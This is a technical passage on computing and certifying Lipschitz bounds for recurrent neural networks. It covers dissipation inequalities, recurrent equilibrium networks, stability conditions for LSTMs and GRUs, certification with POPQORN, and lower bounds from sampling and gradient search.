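The scalar network h_t = tanh(0.9h_{t−1} + x_t) with y_t = h_t shows how exact this can be. Take V = 9Δh² and γ = 10. The dissipation inequality becomes

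10Δh_t² ≤ 9Δh_{t−1}² + 100Δx_t²

Since tanh never enlarges a difference, Δh_t² is at most (0.9Δh_{t−1} + Δx_t)². Subtracting ten times this square from the right side leaves 0.9(Δh_{t−1} − 10Δx_t)², which is never negative. The bound of 10 is the exact limit of the whole-sequence constant. The remainder is zero when the state gap is ten times the input change, the value the gap approaches in the linear network when every input changes by the same amount.

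For a larger network, the slope conditions again turn the requirement into a linear matrix inequality. With a diagonal matrix Λ of multipliers, the matrix with block rows

(−P, 0, W_hᵀΛ)

(0, −γ²I, W_xᵀΛ)

(ΛW_h, ΛW_x, P + W_outᵀW_out − 2Λ)

must have no positive eigenvalue, and P no negative one. A solver minimises γ² over P and Λ. The split program for a fixed horizon had a condition of almost the same form at each step, with a different matrix X_t every time. Using one matrix P at every step replaces N conditions by one, with 67 rows for 3 inputs and 32 hidden units. For the two-unit network, the optimum is exactly 2.41.

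If we remove ‖Δy_t‖² from the inequality and instead require V(Δh_t) ≥ ‖Δy_t‖², adding up the steps bounds each output, including the final one, rather than their total. For the scalar network, V = Δh² gives a bound of 2.29, which is the exact long-horizon limit.

If the contraction test has no solution for the given weights, there may still be a useful bound that grows with sequence length. If the test has a solution when α is allowed to exceed 1, the gap between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of α per step, so there is a finite Lipschitz constant for each sequence length.

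### Unequal initial states

When the two runs start from different states, V(Δh_0) stays in the sum:

total ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ² × total ‖Δx‖² + (a − b)ᵀP(a − b)

The last term is the function d(a, b) left unspecified in the first section. It doesn't depend on the inputs or the horizon, so it becomes negligible over a long sequence with steady disturbances. Schulze and colleagues use a certificate of the same form for their robot.

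If h_0 also counts as an input, the solution gives a bound equal to the larger of γ and the square root of P's largest eigenvalue. For the scalar network these are 10 and 3, so the bound stays at 10.

Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, add the two effects without squaring them. Their bound multiplies the starting error by K/√(1 − α²) and by the Lipschitz constant of the map from state to output. The product of these two factors is 2.29 when α = 0.9 and both K and the Lipschitz constant are 1. This form needs only a contraction factor and a gain, which can come from separate proofs.

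### Building the bound into the network

We can restrict training to networks that satisfy the inequalities above, instead of testing a network after training. This is awkward because the inequalities contain products of the weights with P and Λ, so they are no longer linear when the weights are unknown too. The solver would also have to enforce them after every update.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid the constraint entirely. Their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) combines a linear system with a layer of activations w_t:

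h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h

w_t = φ(C_1 h_t + D_11 w_t + D_12 x_t + b_w)

y_t = C_2 h_t + D_21 w_t + D_22 x_t + b_y

The layer w_t appears on both sides of the second equation, so computing it means finding an equilibrium. In the simpler acyclic version, D_11 has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so each unit depends only on units before it and one pass computes them all. The basic recurrent network is the special case with A = 0, B_1 equal to the identity and D_11 = 0. All stable linear systems and deep feed-forward networks are also special cases.

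A REN is contracting if there are matrices E and R and a positive diagonal Λ for which the symmetric matrix with block rows

(E + Eᵀ − R, −C_1ᵀΛ, AᵀEᵀ)

(−ΛC_1, 2Λ − ΛD_11 − D_11ᵀΛ, B_1ᵀEᵀ)

(EA, EB_1, R)

has only positive eigenvalues. Revay and colleagues work backwards from this condition. They take any square matrix X and form H = XᵀX + εI, with ε a small positive number. H has only positive eigenvalues, whatever X is. They then cut H into nine blocks, set it equal to the matrix above, and solve for the weights.

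An example with one state and one unit takes a few lines. Let X have ones on and above the diagonal and zeros below. Since this X is invertible, we can leave out ε, and H has rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). The bottom right entry gives R = 3. The top left entry then gives 2E − 3 = 1, so E = 2. From EA = 1 and EB_1 = 2 we get A = 0.5 and B_1 = 1. The middle entry gives Λ = 1, and the entry to its left gives C_1 = −1. Without inputs and biases, the network is

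h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + φ(−h_t)

With a slope s between 0 and 1, each step multiplies a small gap by 0.5 − s, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. So the network contracts, although nobody chose the entries of X to make it contract.

To guarantee a gain γ as well, Revay and colleagues add further terms to H before cutting it up. If D_22 is zero, there are two of them. One contains the input weights, the other the output weights, and both are divided by γ. A smaller γ makes H larger, which makes E, R and Λ larger, and dividing by E and Λ then makes the network's weights smaller. Adding an input with EB_2 = 1 and the output y_t = h_t to the example gives E = 2 + 1/γ and

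h_{t+1} = (h_t + 2φ(−h_t) + x_t) / E

For γ = 1, E is 3 and the network's actual gain with ReLU is 0.5. In general, the gain for this X is γ/(1 + γ), so for γ = 10 it is 0.91, about one eleventh of the guaranteed bound. The prescribed γ is an upper bound, and how close a trained network comes to it depends on X. A later section compares the two in experiments.

Training adjusts X and the other free parameters by ordinary gradient descent. The guarantee holds after every update, even if training stops early or goes badly. Revay and colleagues also prove that every REN built to be contracting has a finite gain, even if nobody prescribed one, because the extra terms vanish as γ grows.

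The construction needs many parameters. The matrix X has 2n + q rows and columns for n states and q units. With 75 states and 150 units, X has 90,000 entries and the whole model has about 118,000 parameters, as many as a basic recurrent network with 340 units. The construction also cannot certify a network already trained in the ordinary way. That still requires the matrix inequalities.

### Work since 2025

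*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* uses RENs to control aircraft during fast manoeuvres. The networks' Lipschitz bounds protect stability when the aircraft model is inaccurate.

 
This 2025 work relies on the unconstrained construction above, so ordinary gradient descent can train the controller.

A single gain gives the same bound for slow and fast disturbances. Schulze and colleagues put two identical low-pass filters in front of their REN, so the bound applies to the filtered input change. If each filter keeps 90% of its previous value at every step, a disturbance that alternates in sign from step to step is 361 times smaller when it reaches the network, and the bound on its long-run effect shrinks by the same factor.

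The BiLipREN of Zhang and colleagues has a gain bounded from both sides. For every pair of input sequences and every horizon,

μ‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖ ≤ ν‖Δx‖

The network is meant to let users run it backwards, recovering inputs from outputs without amplifying errors. Its Lipschitz constant must lie between μ and ν, so the upper bound is too high by at most a factor of ν/μ. Establishing this limit doesn't require a search for bad input sequences. However, the network needs as many outputs as inputs, and it cannot ignore any change in its input, whereas a classifier usually has to ignore some. Stacking layers also multiplies both bounds, so five layers with μ = 1 and ν = 2 in each give a range from 1 to 32.

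The University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* describes a hybrid of a linear model and a recurrent network, with constraints on the weights that make the hybrid dissipative. The aim is better predictions on inputs unlike the training data. A dissipation inequality bounds the Lipschitz constant only if it compares two runs, as the one above does.

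### Similar names for different guarantees

The "Lipschitz RNN" of Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, does not come with a prescribed Lipschitz constant. Its name refers to the activation function in a continuous-time network:

dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b), y = Dh

Their theorem gives conditions under which every trajectory converges exponentially to an equilibrium. One version requires W to be invertible and the symmetric part of A to have only negative eigenvalues, all larger in absolute value than the spectral norm of W.

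That version implies a gain, although the theorem does not state one. Let c be the smallest absolute eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, minus the spectral norm of W. Two trajectories with the same input approach each other at a rate of at least c, so the continuous-time gain is at most ‖D‖‖U‖/c. But Erichson and colleagues note that training can still move the weights out of the stable region, although their method makes this less likely.

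The computer also runs a discretised version of the equation, which a large time step can make unstable. With one unit, A = −3 and W = 0.1, the condition holds comfortably, but an Euler step of length 1 multiplies small gaps by a number between −2 and −1.9, so they grow. With a step of 0.1, the factor is about 0.7 and they shrink.

Davydov and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a recurrent network's equilibrium, not of its response to a whole sequence. They hold the input fixed, let the network settle, and bound how far the equilibrium moves when the input changes. For h_t = −0.9h_{t−1} + x_t, the equilibrium is x/1.9, so that constant is about 0.53. The same network's whole-sequence constant tends to 10 as the sequence gets longer, because the effect of an input change that alternates in sign builds up at every step.

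## What changes for LSTMs and GRUs?

In the basic recurrent network the weights are constant, and the input sequence affects the Jacobian only through slopes between 0 and 1. Every upper bound so far depends on this. Two common gated networks, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), lack this property because they multiply parts of their state by numbers that depend on the input.

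An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state h_t and a cell state c_t. Its updates are

f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + V_f x_t + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i h_{t−1} + V_i x_t + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o h_{t−1} + V_o x_t + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t−1} + V_g x_t + b_g)

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

where all products of vectors are entry by entry. Here σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and has a slope of at most 1/4. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate g_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state reaches h_t.

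If v is the input to the forget gate, the derivative of c_t with respect to v is f_t(1 − f_t)c_{t−1}, which grows with the cell state. When f_t = 0.5, the derivative is 0.5 for a cell state of 2 and 25 for a cell state of 100. The semidefinite programs from earlier do not apply directly, because their slope condition is for functions of one variable and f_t c_{t−1} is a product of two variables.

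The tanh in the last equation reduces this sensitivity when the cell state is near 100, because tanh is nearly flat there. But later inputs can bring the cell state back to where tanh is steep. Suppose the inputs can set each gate separately. A hundred steps with f_t and i_t g_t close to 1 raise the cell state to almost 100. One step with f_t = 0.5 and i_t near 0 halves it, and fifty steps with f_t close to 1 and i_t g_t close to −1 bring it back to about zero. If the output gate is open, a small change to v at the halving step then changes the final output by about 25 times as much. Doubling the number of steps before and after the halving step doubles this factor, so with unrestricted inputs no finite bound holds at every horizon.

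### Limits on the state

If the forget gate never exceeds some f_max below 1, then |c_t| ≤ f_max |c_{t−1}| + 1 for each entry of the cell state. An entry that starts at zero therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − f_max) in absolute value, which is 10 for f_max = 0.9 and 100 for f_max = 0.99. An entry that starts outside this range moves towards it. With f_max = 0.9, one that starts at 50 is at most 10.2 after 50 steps. Miller and Hardt prove the limit for a zero initial state and point out that the map from one state to the next has no Lipschitz constant unless the cell state is bounded.

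An f_max below 1 requires bounded inputs, because a large enough input can push the sigmoid arbitrarily close to 1. If a is the largest value that can enter the forget gate's sigmoid, the bound on the cell state is 1 + e^a. This is about 10 for a = 2.2, 100 for a = 4.6 and 1,000 for a = 6.9, so moderately larger weights can make the bound far looser.

The GRU has no separate cell state:

z_t = σ(W_z h_{t−1} + V_z x_t + b_z)

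r_t = σ(W_r h_{t−1} + V_r x_t + b_r)

n_t = tanh(W_n (r_t h_{t−1}) + V_n x_t + b_n)

h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) n_t

Each entry of a GRU's new state h_t is a weighted average of its old value and a tanh output n_t, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that for bounded inputs, any other starting state enters this range after finitely many steps. Once the state is in this range, the derivative of h_t with respect to the update gate z_t, which is h_{t−1} − n_t, is at most 2 in absolute value. The sigmoid that computes z_t has slope at most 1/4, so a change in the sigmoid's input changes the state through z_t by at most half as much.

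As with the tanh unit in the previous section, a bounded state does not make the network stable. Consider a one-unit GRU whose gates have zero weights and biases, so both gates are always 0.5. With W_n = 4 and V_n = 1, the update is h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + 0.5 tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t). When later inputs are zero, a nonzero state settles at 0.957 or −0.957, depending on its sign. These are the same values as for the tanh unit, and again no single Lipschitz bound holds for all sequence lengths.

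### Weight conditions for LSTMs

Miller and Hardt give conditions under which an LSTM forgets its initial state. They measure each recurrent matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values, and require

- less than 1 − f_max for W_i and W_o
- at most (1 − f_max)/4 for W_g
- less than (1 − f_max)² for W_f

For f_max = 0.9 these limits are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01. For f_max = 0.99 the limit on W_f is only 0.0001, so in an LSTM with a long memory the previous hidden state can have almost no influence on the gates. The limit on W_f is the tightest because the forget gate multiplies the cell state, which can be as large as 1/(1 − f_max).

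Under these conditions, the largest entry of the gap between two states shrinks at every step, but the Euclidean size of the gap may take longer to shrink. With 100 units and a largest entry that shrinks by 10% per step, the Euclidean size is guaranteed to be smaller than at the start after 26 steps. Miller and Hardt leave open whether it also shrinks in a single step.

*Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a less restrictive condition is enough for incremental input-to-state stability. This property means that the gap between two runs is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the initial gap and fades with time, and the second depends on the largest input difference. The second term can be any continuous, increasing function that starts at zero, such as a square root, so the property alone does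 not give a Lipschitz constant. In the paper's proof, however, the second term is proportional to the largest input difference, which does give one.

The proof follows only two numbers, the Euclidean sizes of the gaps in c and h. Let i_max, o_max and g_max be the largest absolute values of the other gates and the candidate, and let c_max = i_max g_max/(1 − f_max) be the limit on the cell state. A gap in h reaches the cell state through the forget gate, the candidate and the input gate, and the three effects add up to at most

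α = ¼ c_max ‖W_f‖ + i_max ‖W_g‖ + ¼ g_max ‖W_i‖

times the size of that gap. Without input differences, multiplying the two gap sizes by the matrix with rows

(f_max, α)

(o_max f_max, o_max α + ¼ tanh(c_max) ‖W_o‖)

gives upper limits on their sizes one step later. If the matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue is below 1, the network is incrementally stable. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, a 2023 paper on controller design, uses the same condition to compute an incremental Lyapunov function, a measure of the gap between two runs much like the storage function V in the previous section.

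This gives a Lipschitz bound if we add the input difference's contribution to both rows and hold that difference constant. We take the value at which the limit on the gap in h settles, divide it by the input difference, and multiply by ‖W_out‖. The result is an upper bound on the whole-sequence constant at every horizon because, as in the scalar linear network, the effects of delayed inputs add up and none of them is negative.

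A one-unit LSTM with constant gates shows how much these conditions give away:

c_t = 0.9c_{t−1} + 0.5 tanh(w h_{t−1} + x_t), h_t = 0.5 tanh(c_t)

One step multiplies a small gap in c by a number between 0.9 and 0.9 + 0.25w, so the network contracts for every w between −7.6 and 0.4. The condition of Terzi and colleagues holds for w between −0.4 and 0.4, and Miller and Hardt's holds only for w between −0.025 and 0.025. For w = 0.2, the two-number calculation gives a whole-sequence bound of 5, which is the exact limit. For negative w, the calculation is too pessimistic because norms discard signs, so it treats feedback that pulls the state back as if it pushed the state away.

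### What the LSTM conditions cost

In their 2019 experiments, Miller and Hardt rescaled the rows of the weight matrices after every training step to meet their conditions. The constrained LSTM matched the unconstrained one at modelling chorales and came close at labelling the words in travel queries. It did worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 95.7 to 113.2 on the word-prediction task and the character-prediction score rising from 1.4 to 1.9 bits. The constrained LSTM still predicted words better than either basic recurrent network, so gates are useful even with very small recurrent weights.

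The unconstrained text models failed the conditions, but the effect of their initial states still seemed to fade. Miller and Hardt ran the models on real text and used gradient ascent to look for pairs of hidden states that stay far apart. The gaps between the states they found shrank over about 80 steps for the character model and about 100 for the word model. This search on real data is evidence rather than proof, and it does not cover inputs unlike the text.

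Terzi and colleagues trained a seven-unit LSTM to model a simulated chemical reactor, with a penalty for violating their condition. The model fitted the test data well (96.5% on an index where 100% is a perfect match), and the largest eigenvalue was 0.95. But the spectral norms of W_f, W_i and W_o had all fallen to 0.01, while that of W_g was 0.4, so the gates depended almost entirely on the current input and hardly at all on the hidden state. This worked for the reactor but may not for a task in which what the network should forget depends on what it has stored.

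*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the condition by tightening the limits on the state. The original limits assume that entries of h can be as large as 1, but they are at most o_max tanh(c_max), which is less than 1. Using this smaller value lowers the limits on the gates and therefore c_max, and the calculation can be repeated with the new c_max. For a one-unit LSTM with inputs between −1 and 1, zero biases and all weights equal to 1, c_max falls from 7.12 to 6.26 after one repetition and approaches 6.16 with further repetitions.

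Their gate formula also keeps the sign of the bias, which the original formula drops. If the weights contribute at most 1 to the forget gate's input and the bias is −2, the original formula gives f_max = σ(3) = 0.95, while the new one gives σ(0) = 0.5. This reduces the factor 1/(1 − f_max) from 21 to 2.

Yoshihara and colleagues use the tighter limits to bound an LSTM's recovery time, the number of steps after a faulty stretch of input until its output is back within a chosen tolerance of the normal output. For example, if the bound on the gap between the two outputs starts at 10 and shrinks by 5% per step, it takes 90 steps to reach 0.1. They can also train the LSTM to have a shorter recovery time, but this makes it somewhat less accurate.

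Other recent stability results for gated networks bound different quantities. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a condition under which the size of an LSTM's state is bounded in terms of the size of its input. Like a plain gain, this bound does not limit the difference between two runs.

### The condition for GRUs

For a GRU that starts between −1 and 1, with inputs in the same range, Bonassi and colleagues bound the gap between two states in a single line. Let ‖·‖ now mean the largest row sum of absolute values, and let z_max, r_max and n_max be the largest values of the gates and the candidate. With equal inputs, one step multiplies the largest entry of the gap by at most

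z + (1 − z) ‖W_n‖ (r_max + ¼‖W_r‖) + ¼(1 + n_max) ‖W_z‖

where z is the value of the update gate. If this is below 1 at z = z_max, the network is incrementally stable. After rearranging, the condition is

‖W_n‖ (r_max + ¼‖W_r‖) < 1 − ¼(1 + n_max) ‖W_z‖ / (1 − z_max)

For the one-unit GRU with constant gates, the condition is |W_n| < 2. The limit of 2 is exact for positive W_n because the network has two resting states whenever W_n exceeds 2.

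In trained networks, the division by 1 − z_max can make the condition very hard to meet. Bonassi and colleagues trained GRUs with three layers of seven units to model four connected water tanks. Without a penalty, the left side of the condition exceeded the right by more than 3,000. Ordinary weights can produce a gap this large. For example, if the largest value that can enter the update gate is 7.1, and the recurrent weights contribute 5 of that, the last term alone is about 3,000.

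The penalised network met the condition in every layer and fitted the test data almost as well, at 97.05% against 97.21%, but needed 640 passes through the training data instead of 383. The tanks appeared to be incrementally stable in 2,000 random simulations, so the penalty did not exclude the behaviour the network had to learn. The unpenalised network may be stable too, even though it failed the test with a violation of 3,000.

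*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the looseness of the GRU conditions to worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants. It analyses a control loop in which a gated network estimates a quantity that no physical sensor measures. The loop's stability is a different property from the network having a small Lipschitz constant.

### Certifying one input with POPQORN

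A classifier's user may only need to know how far one particular input sequence can change before the prediction does. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, compute a guaranteed answer for basic recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. Their method starts with a base sequence and lets every time step, or frame, change by up to ε. It then works as follows:

1. Find a range for every value that enters a gate or the candidate.
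2. Enclose each product, such as σ(v)z or σ(v)tanh(z), between two planes over the rectangle of possible v and z.
3. Substitute these planes backwards from the output to the inputs, which gives a linear upper and lower bound on each class score.
4. Check whether the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.
5. Repeat with a larger or smaller ε, by binary search, to find the largest radius that passes.

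For example, if v lies between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1, then σ(v)z lies between 0.26z and 0.74z. POPQORN looks for tight planes by gradient descent. A larger ε makes the rectangles larger and the planes looser, and the errors build up over the sequence.

The result compares perturbed sequences with a single base sequence. It is not a Lipschitz constant because it does not cover other pairs of sequences. The slopes of the planes do not bound the network's derivatives either. For example, two horizontal planes at the maximum and minimum of σ(v)z correctly enclose the product, but their slopes are zero even where the product's derivatives are not.

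In the 2019 experiments, Ko and colleagues split images of handwritten digits into frames and compared the certified radius with the smallest change that an attack needed to alter the prediction. These are their averages for networks with 32 units, with the Euclidean size of the change per frame:

| Network | Frames | Certified radius | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 0.203 | 1.377 | 6.8 |
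| Basic | 7 | 0.105 | 1.030 | 9.9 |
| Basic | 14 | 0.049 | 0.758 | 15.4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.232 | 1.332 | 5.7 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.140 | 1.073 | 7.7 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.059 | 0.909 | 15.3 |

The true safe radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the perturbation found by the attack. The ratio between these two bounds more than doubles from 4 frames to 14, but it is no larger for LSTMs than for basic networks, so the gate products did not make these certificates noticeably looser. They did make the certificates slow to compute, and a server with 16 GPUs took about 4 hours to certify 1,000 samples with 4 frames and a day with 14.

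Ko and colleagues also computed a certified radius for each frame separately. In an LSTM that classified questions by the type of answer expected, the words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole sequence cannot show which step is the most sensitive.

Later verifiers built on the idea of substituting linear bounds backwards. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* describes versions that run efficiently on GPUs and handle general network architectures. Branch and bound can tighten their bounds.

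### Local constants from bounds on the Jacobian

We can get a Lipschitz constant for a region by bounding the Jacobian there instead of the output. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) does this for feed-forward networks. Like the interval method described earlier, it turns ranges for the activation functions' inputs into ranges for the Jacobian's entries, but it works backwards from the output and does not bisect the region.

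RecurJac's accuracy comes from a refinement that uses the sign of the later layers' effect on the output. If that sign is known, the slope that produces the largest Jacobian entry is also known. The algorithm fixes that slope, merges it into the neighbouring weight matrices and continues with one fewer layer. In the 2018 experiments, this lowered some local Lipschitz constants by up to two orders of magnitude compared with earlier algorithms.

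RecurJac does not cover LSTMs or GRUs as it stands. It assumes that the Jacobian is a product of constant weight matrices and nonnegative slopes. In an LSTM, the factor f_t(1 − f_t)c_{t−1} can be negative because it has the sign of the cell state, and several paths lead from one step to the next. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* uses linear bounds that can in principle handle other architectures, but it derives them in detail only for feed-forward ReLU networks. A gated network would also need linear bounds for its elementwise products.

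Ordinary interval arithmetic can bound these products. If the forget gate stays between 0.6 and 0.8 and the cell state between 1 and 2, the factor f_t(1 − f_t)c_{t−1} lies between 0.16 and 0.48. The global calculation with f_max = 0.8 gives a bound of 1.25, because it allows a cell state of up to 5 and a sigmoid slope of 1/4. If the cell state instead lies between −1 and 2, the factor ranges from −0.24 to 0.48, so its sign is unknown. As in basic recurrent networks, the ranges tend to widen with every step.

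## What can sampling and gradient search establish?

The Lipschitz constant is at least the ratio of output change to input change for any pair of distinct input sequences, so one pair proves a lower bound, apart from rounding error. For a local constant, both sequences must lie in the region. Computing the ratio only requires running the network, so the gate products that complicate upper bounds for LSTMs and GRUs make no difference.

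No number of ratios proves an upper bound. Suppose we have tested a ReLU network with one input on a million pairs. Pick a value c that is more than a small distance w from the last input of every tested sequence. Then add three ReLU units that read only the current input and together contribute

M (ReLU(x_t − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x_t − c) + ReLU(x_t − c − w))

to the output. This term is zero unless x_t is within w of c, where it rises and falls with slope M. The final outputs for all million pairs stay the same, but the final-output constant is now at least M, and M can be any number we like.

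To turn samples into an upper bound, we also need a fact derived from the weights, such as a limit on how quickly the slopes change. The slope of tanh changes by at most 0.77 per unit of input, so if we measure it at points 0.1 apart, we miss its maximum by at most 0.04. But this takes too many points when there are many inputs, since a grid with the same spacing for 20 inputs between −1 and 1 has about 10²⁶ points.

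### Random pairs

The simplest search compares random pairs of sequences:

1. Draw a base sequence u from the allowed inputs.
2. Draw a small random perturbation d and set v = u + d.
3. Run the network on both and compute ‖f(v) − f(u)‖ / ‖v − u‖.
4. Repeat, and keep the largest ratio.

Each pair requires two runs of the network. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 10 million pairs, with base inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. For a network with 3 inputs and 32 hidden units run for 100 steps, that many pairs take about 2 × 10¹² multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds.

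Recorded data can supply the pairs instead. Running the network once on each of 10,000 recorded sequences gives the ratios for about 50 million pairs. However, the sequences in most of these pairs are far apart, so the ratio averages the slope over the whole distance. For example, tanh has a ratio of 0.48 between −2 and 2, although its slope at zero is 1.

### The Jacobian at sampled sequences

For a very small perturbation d, the ratio at a base sequence is ‖Jd‖ / ‖d‖, where J is the Jacobian there. This ratio depends heavily on the direction of d. In the scalar linear network with factor 0.9, run for ten steps, raising every input by the same amount gives a ratio of 2.06, while alternating the sign of that change from step to step gives 0.11. The spectral norm of J is the largest ratio over all directions, here 2.15, so no number of small random perturbations at the same base sequence can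 give a better bound.

This leads to a search over base sequences alone:

1. Draw a base sequence, run the network and store the slope matrices.
2. For each of the p outputs, do one backward pass, which gives one row of the Jacobian.
3. Compute the spectral norm of the matrix made of these p rows.
4. Repeat, and keep the largest norm.

A backward pass applies the chain rule from the last step to the first. For the final output number i of a basic recurrent network, it starts with q_N = D_N w_i, where w_i is row i of W_out written as a column. It then computes q_t = D_t W_hᵀ q_{t+1} for each earlier step, and the derivatives with respect to x_t are W_xᵀ q_t. Each pass takes about as long as running the network once. Each output number needs its own pass, so a model that predicts three water levels needs three passes per base sequence for the final-output constant and 300 for the whole-sequence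 constant over 100 steps.

When p is large, power iteration avoids computing every row. In each round, a forward pass computes Jv by following a perturbation v of length 1 through the stored slopes, and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. After rescaling to length 1, the new vector is closer to the direction J stretches most. If the second-largest singular value is 90% of the largest, 20 rounds shrink the vector's component along the second singular direction, relative to its component along the first, to 1.5% of its starting value. ‖Jv‖ is a valid lower bound in every round, so stopping early is safe here, unlike in the product of weight norms.

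Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared a small feed-forward network's Jacobian norms at the training points with the ratios of output distance to input distance for pairs of training points. Before training, the largest Jacobian norm was 0.37 and the largest ratio was 0.17. After 50,000 passes through the data, they were 19.4 and 8.8.

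Power iteration made the norm computations up to ten times faster, but Jacobians still take a lot of computation for large models. By one estimate, computing the Jacobian norms once for the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, takes almost as much computation as training the network.

When the perturbation is large, a pair of sequences can give a larger lower bound than the Jacobian at either sequence. For tanh, the pair 2 and −2 has a ratio of 0.48, but the slope at x = 2 is 0.07. Somewhere on the straight line between two sequences, however, the Jacobian's norm is at least as large as their ratio, so we can improve on a good pair by computing Jacobians along that line.

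### How close do sampled Jacobians come?

In a 2023 example, Khromov and Singh used a network with only two inputs, so they could sample a square region densely. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the square, while the product of weight norms was 389.1. They attribute the small difference between the first two values to the training points lying close to the boundary between classes, where a classifier changes fastest. This explanation may not apply to a recurrent network that predicts a physical quantity, because it has no such boundary.

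*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compared the largest sampled gradient norm with the exact local Lipschitz constant of small ReLU networks. The sampled value was on average 42% too low for networks that classified handwritten digits and 33% too low for networks trained on synthetic data. Each sampled estimate took about 0.3 seconds.

*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by choosing where to sample next. Its algorithm divides the input region into boxes and scores each one by the largest norm found there so far plus a bonus, which is larger for boxes with few samples and widely varying norms. The next sample comes from the box with the highest score, and the algorithm occasionally halves that box along its longest side. With 60,000 samples per network, it came closer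 to the true constant than uniform sampling did.

Those networks had few inputs. The algorithm doubles the number of samples between one split and the next, so 60,000 samples allow only 15 splits. For a recurrent network with 3 inputs at each of 100 steps, at least 285 of the 300 sides would never be halved.

Software can also return a wrong Jacobian for ReLU networks. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. But the PyTorch library sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and so computes 2 at x = 0. Nazarov and colleagues point out that sampling always gives a lower bound if the computed matrix belongs to Clarke's generalized Jacobian, but the slope of 2 does not. Random inputs almost never land exactly on a corner, where a ReLU's input is zero, but the all-zero sequence puts every unit there if the network has no biases and h_0 is zero. Moving the sequence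 slightly in a random direction avoids the problem.

### Gradient ascent on the ratio

Random sampling does not use what earlier samples reveal about where the ratio is large. Gradient ascent does, by treating both the base sequence u and the perturbation d as variables:

1. Start from a random u and d.
2. Run the network on u and u + d and compute the ratio.
3. Backpropagate through both runs to find how the ratio changes with each entry of u and d.
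4. Move u and d a small step in the direction that raises the ratio.
5. Stop when the ratio no longer improves, then restart from new random values. Keep the largest ratio found.

Each step requires two runs and two backward passes, so a search with five starts of 1,000 steps each takes about as much computation as 10,000 random pairs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer used five starts and stopped each one after ten rounds without improvement. Their search consistently found larger ratios than their 10 million random pairs.

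Revay and colleagues used the same kind of search in 2020 to compare the whole-sequence constants of several recurrent models, and they describe the result as a lower bound. Such a bound can be close to the true constant. For example, in 2021 they reported an observed ratio of 8.8 for a recurrent equilibrium network with a guaranteed upper bound of 10.

For small perturbations, changing d has the same effect as power iteration, since it turns the perturbation towards the direction the network amplifies most at the current base sequence. Changing u moves the search towards base sequences with larger Jacobians. The Jacobian's spectral norm at the final u is therefore worth computing, since this takes little extra time and may raise the bound further.

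If u and u + d lie in the same linear piece of a ReLU network, the ratio does not depend on u, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move the base sequence. ReLU networks therefore need perturbations large enough to put the two sequences in different pieces.

### Extrapolating from sampled maxima

A sampled maximum is usually too low, and CLEVER tries to estimate by how much. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced this method to estimate how far an image can change before a classifier's prediction does. It works as follows:

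1. Choose an image, another class and a ball of radius R around the image.
2. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball. At each, compute the gradient norm of the gap between the predicted class's score and the other class's score. Keep only the largest norm.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point a as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
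5. Divide the score gap at the image by a to get the estimated safe radius, up to a limit of R.

This costs 512,000 backward passes for each image and class. The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most y as

exp(−((a − y)/b)^c)

for y below a, and 1 for y above it. The numbers b and c set its width and shape. The justification is a theorem about the largest of many independent samples. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of their rescaled maximum can approach only three types of limit, if it approaches one at all. The reverse Weibull is the only one of the three with a finite upper end point, and gradient norms in a ball have a finite maximum.

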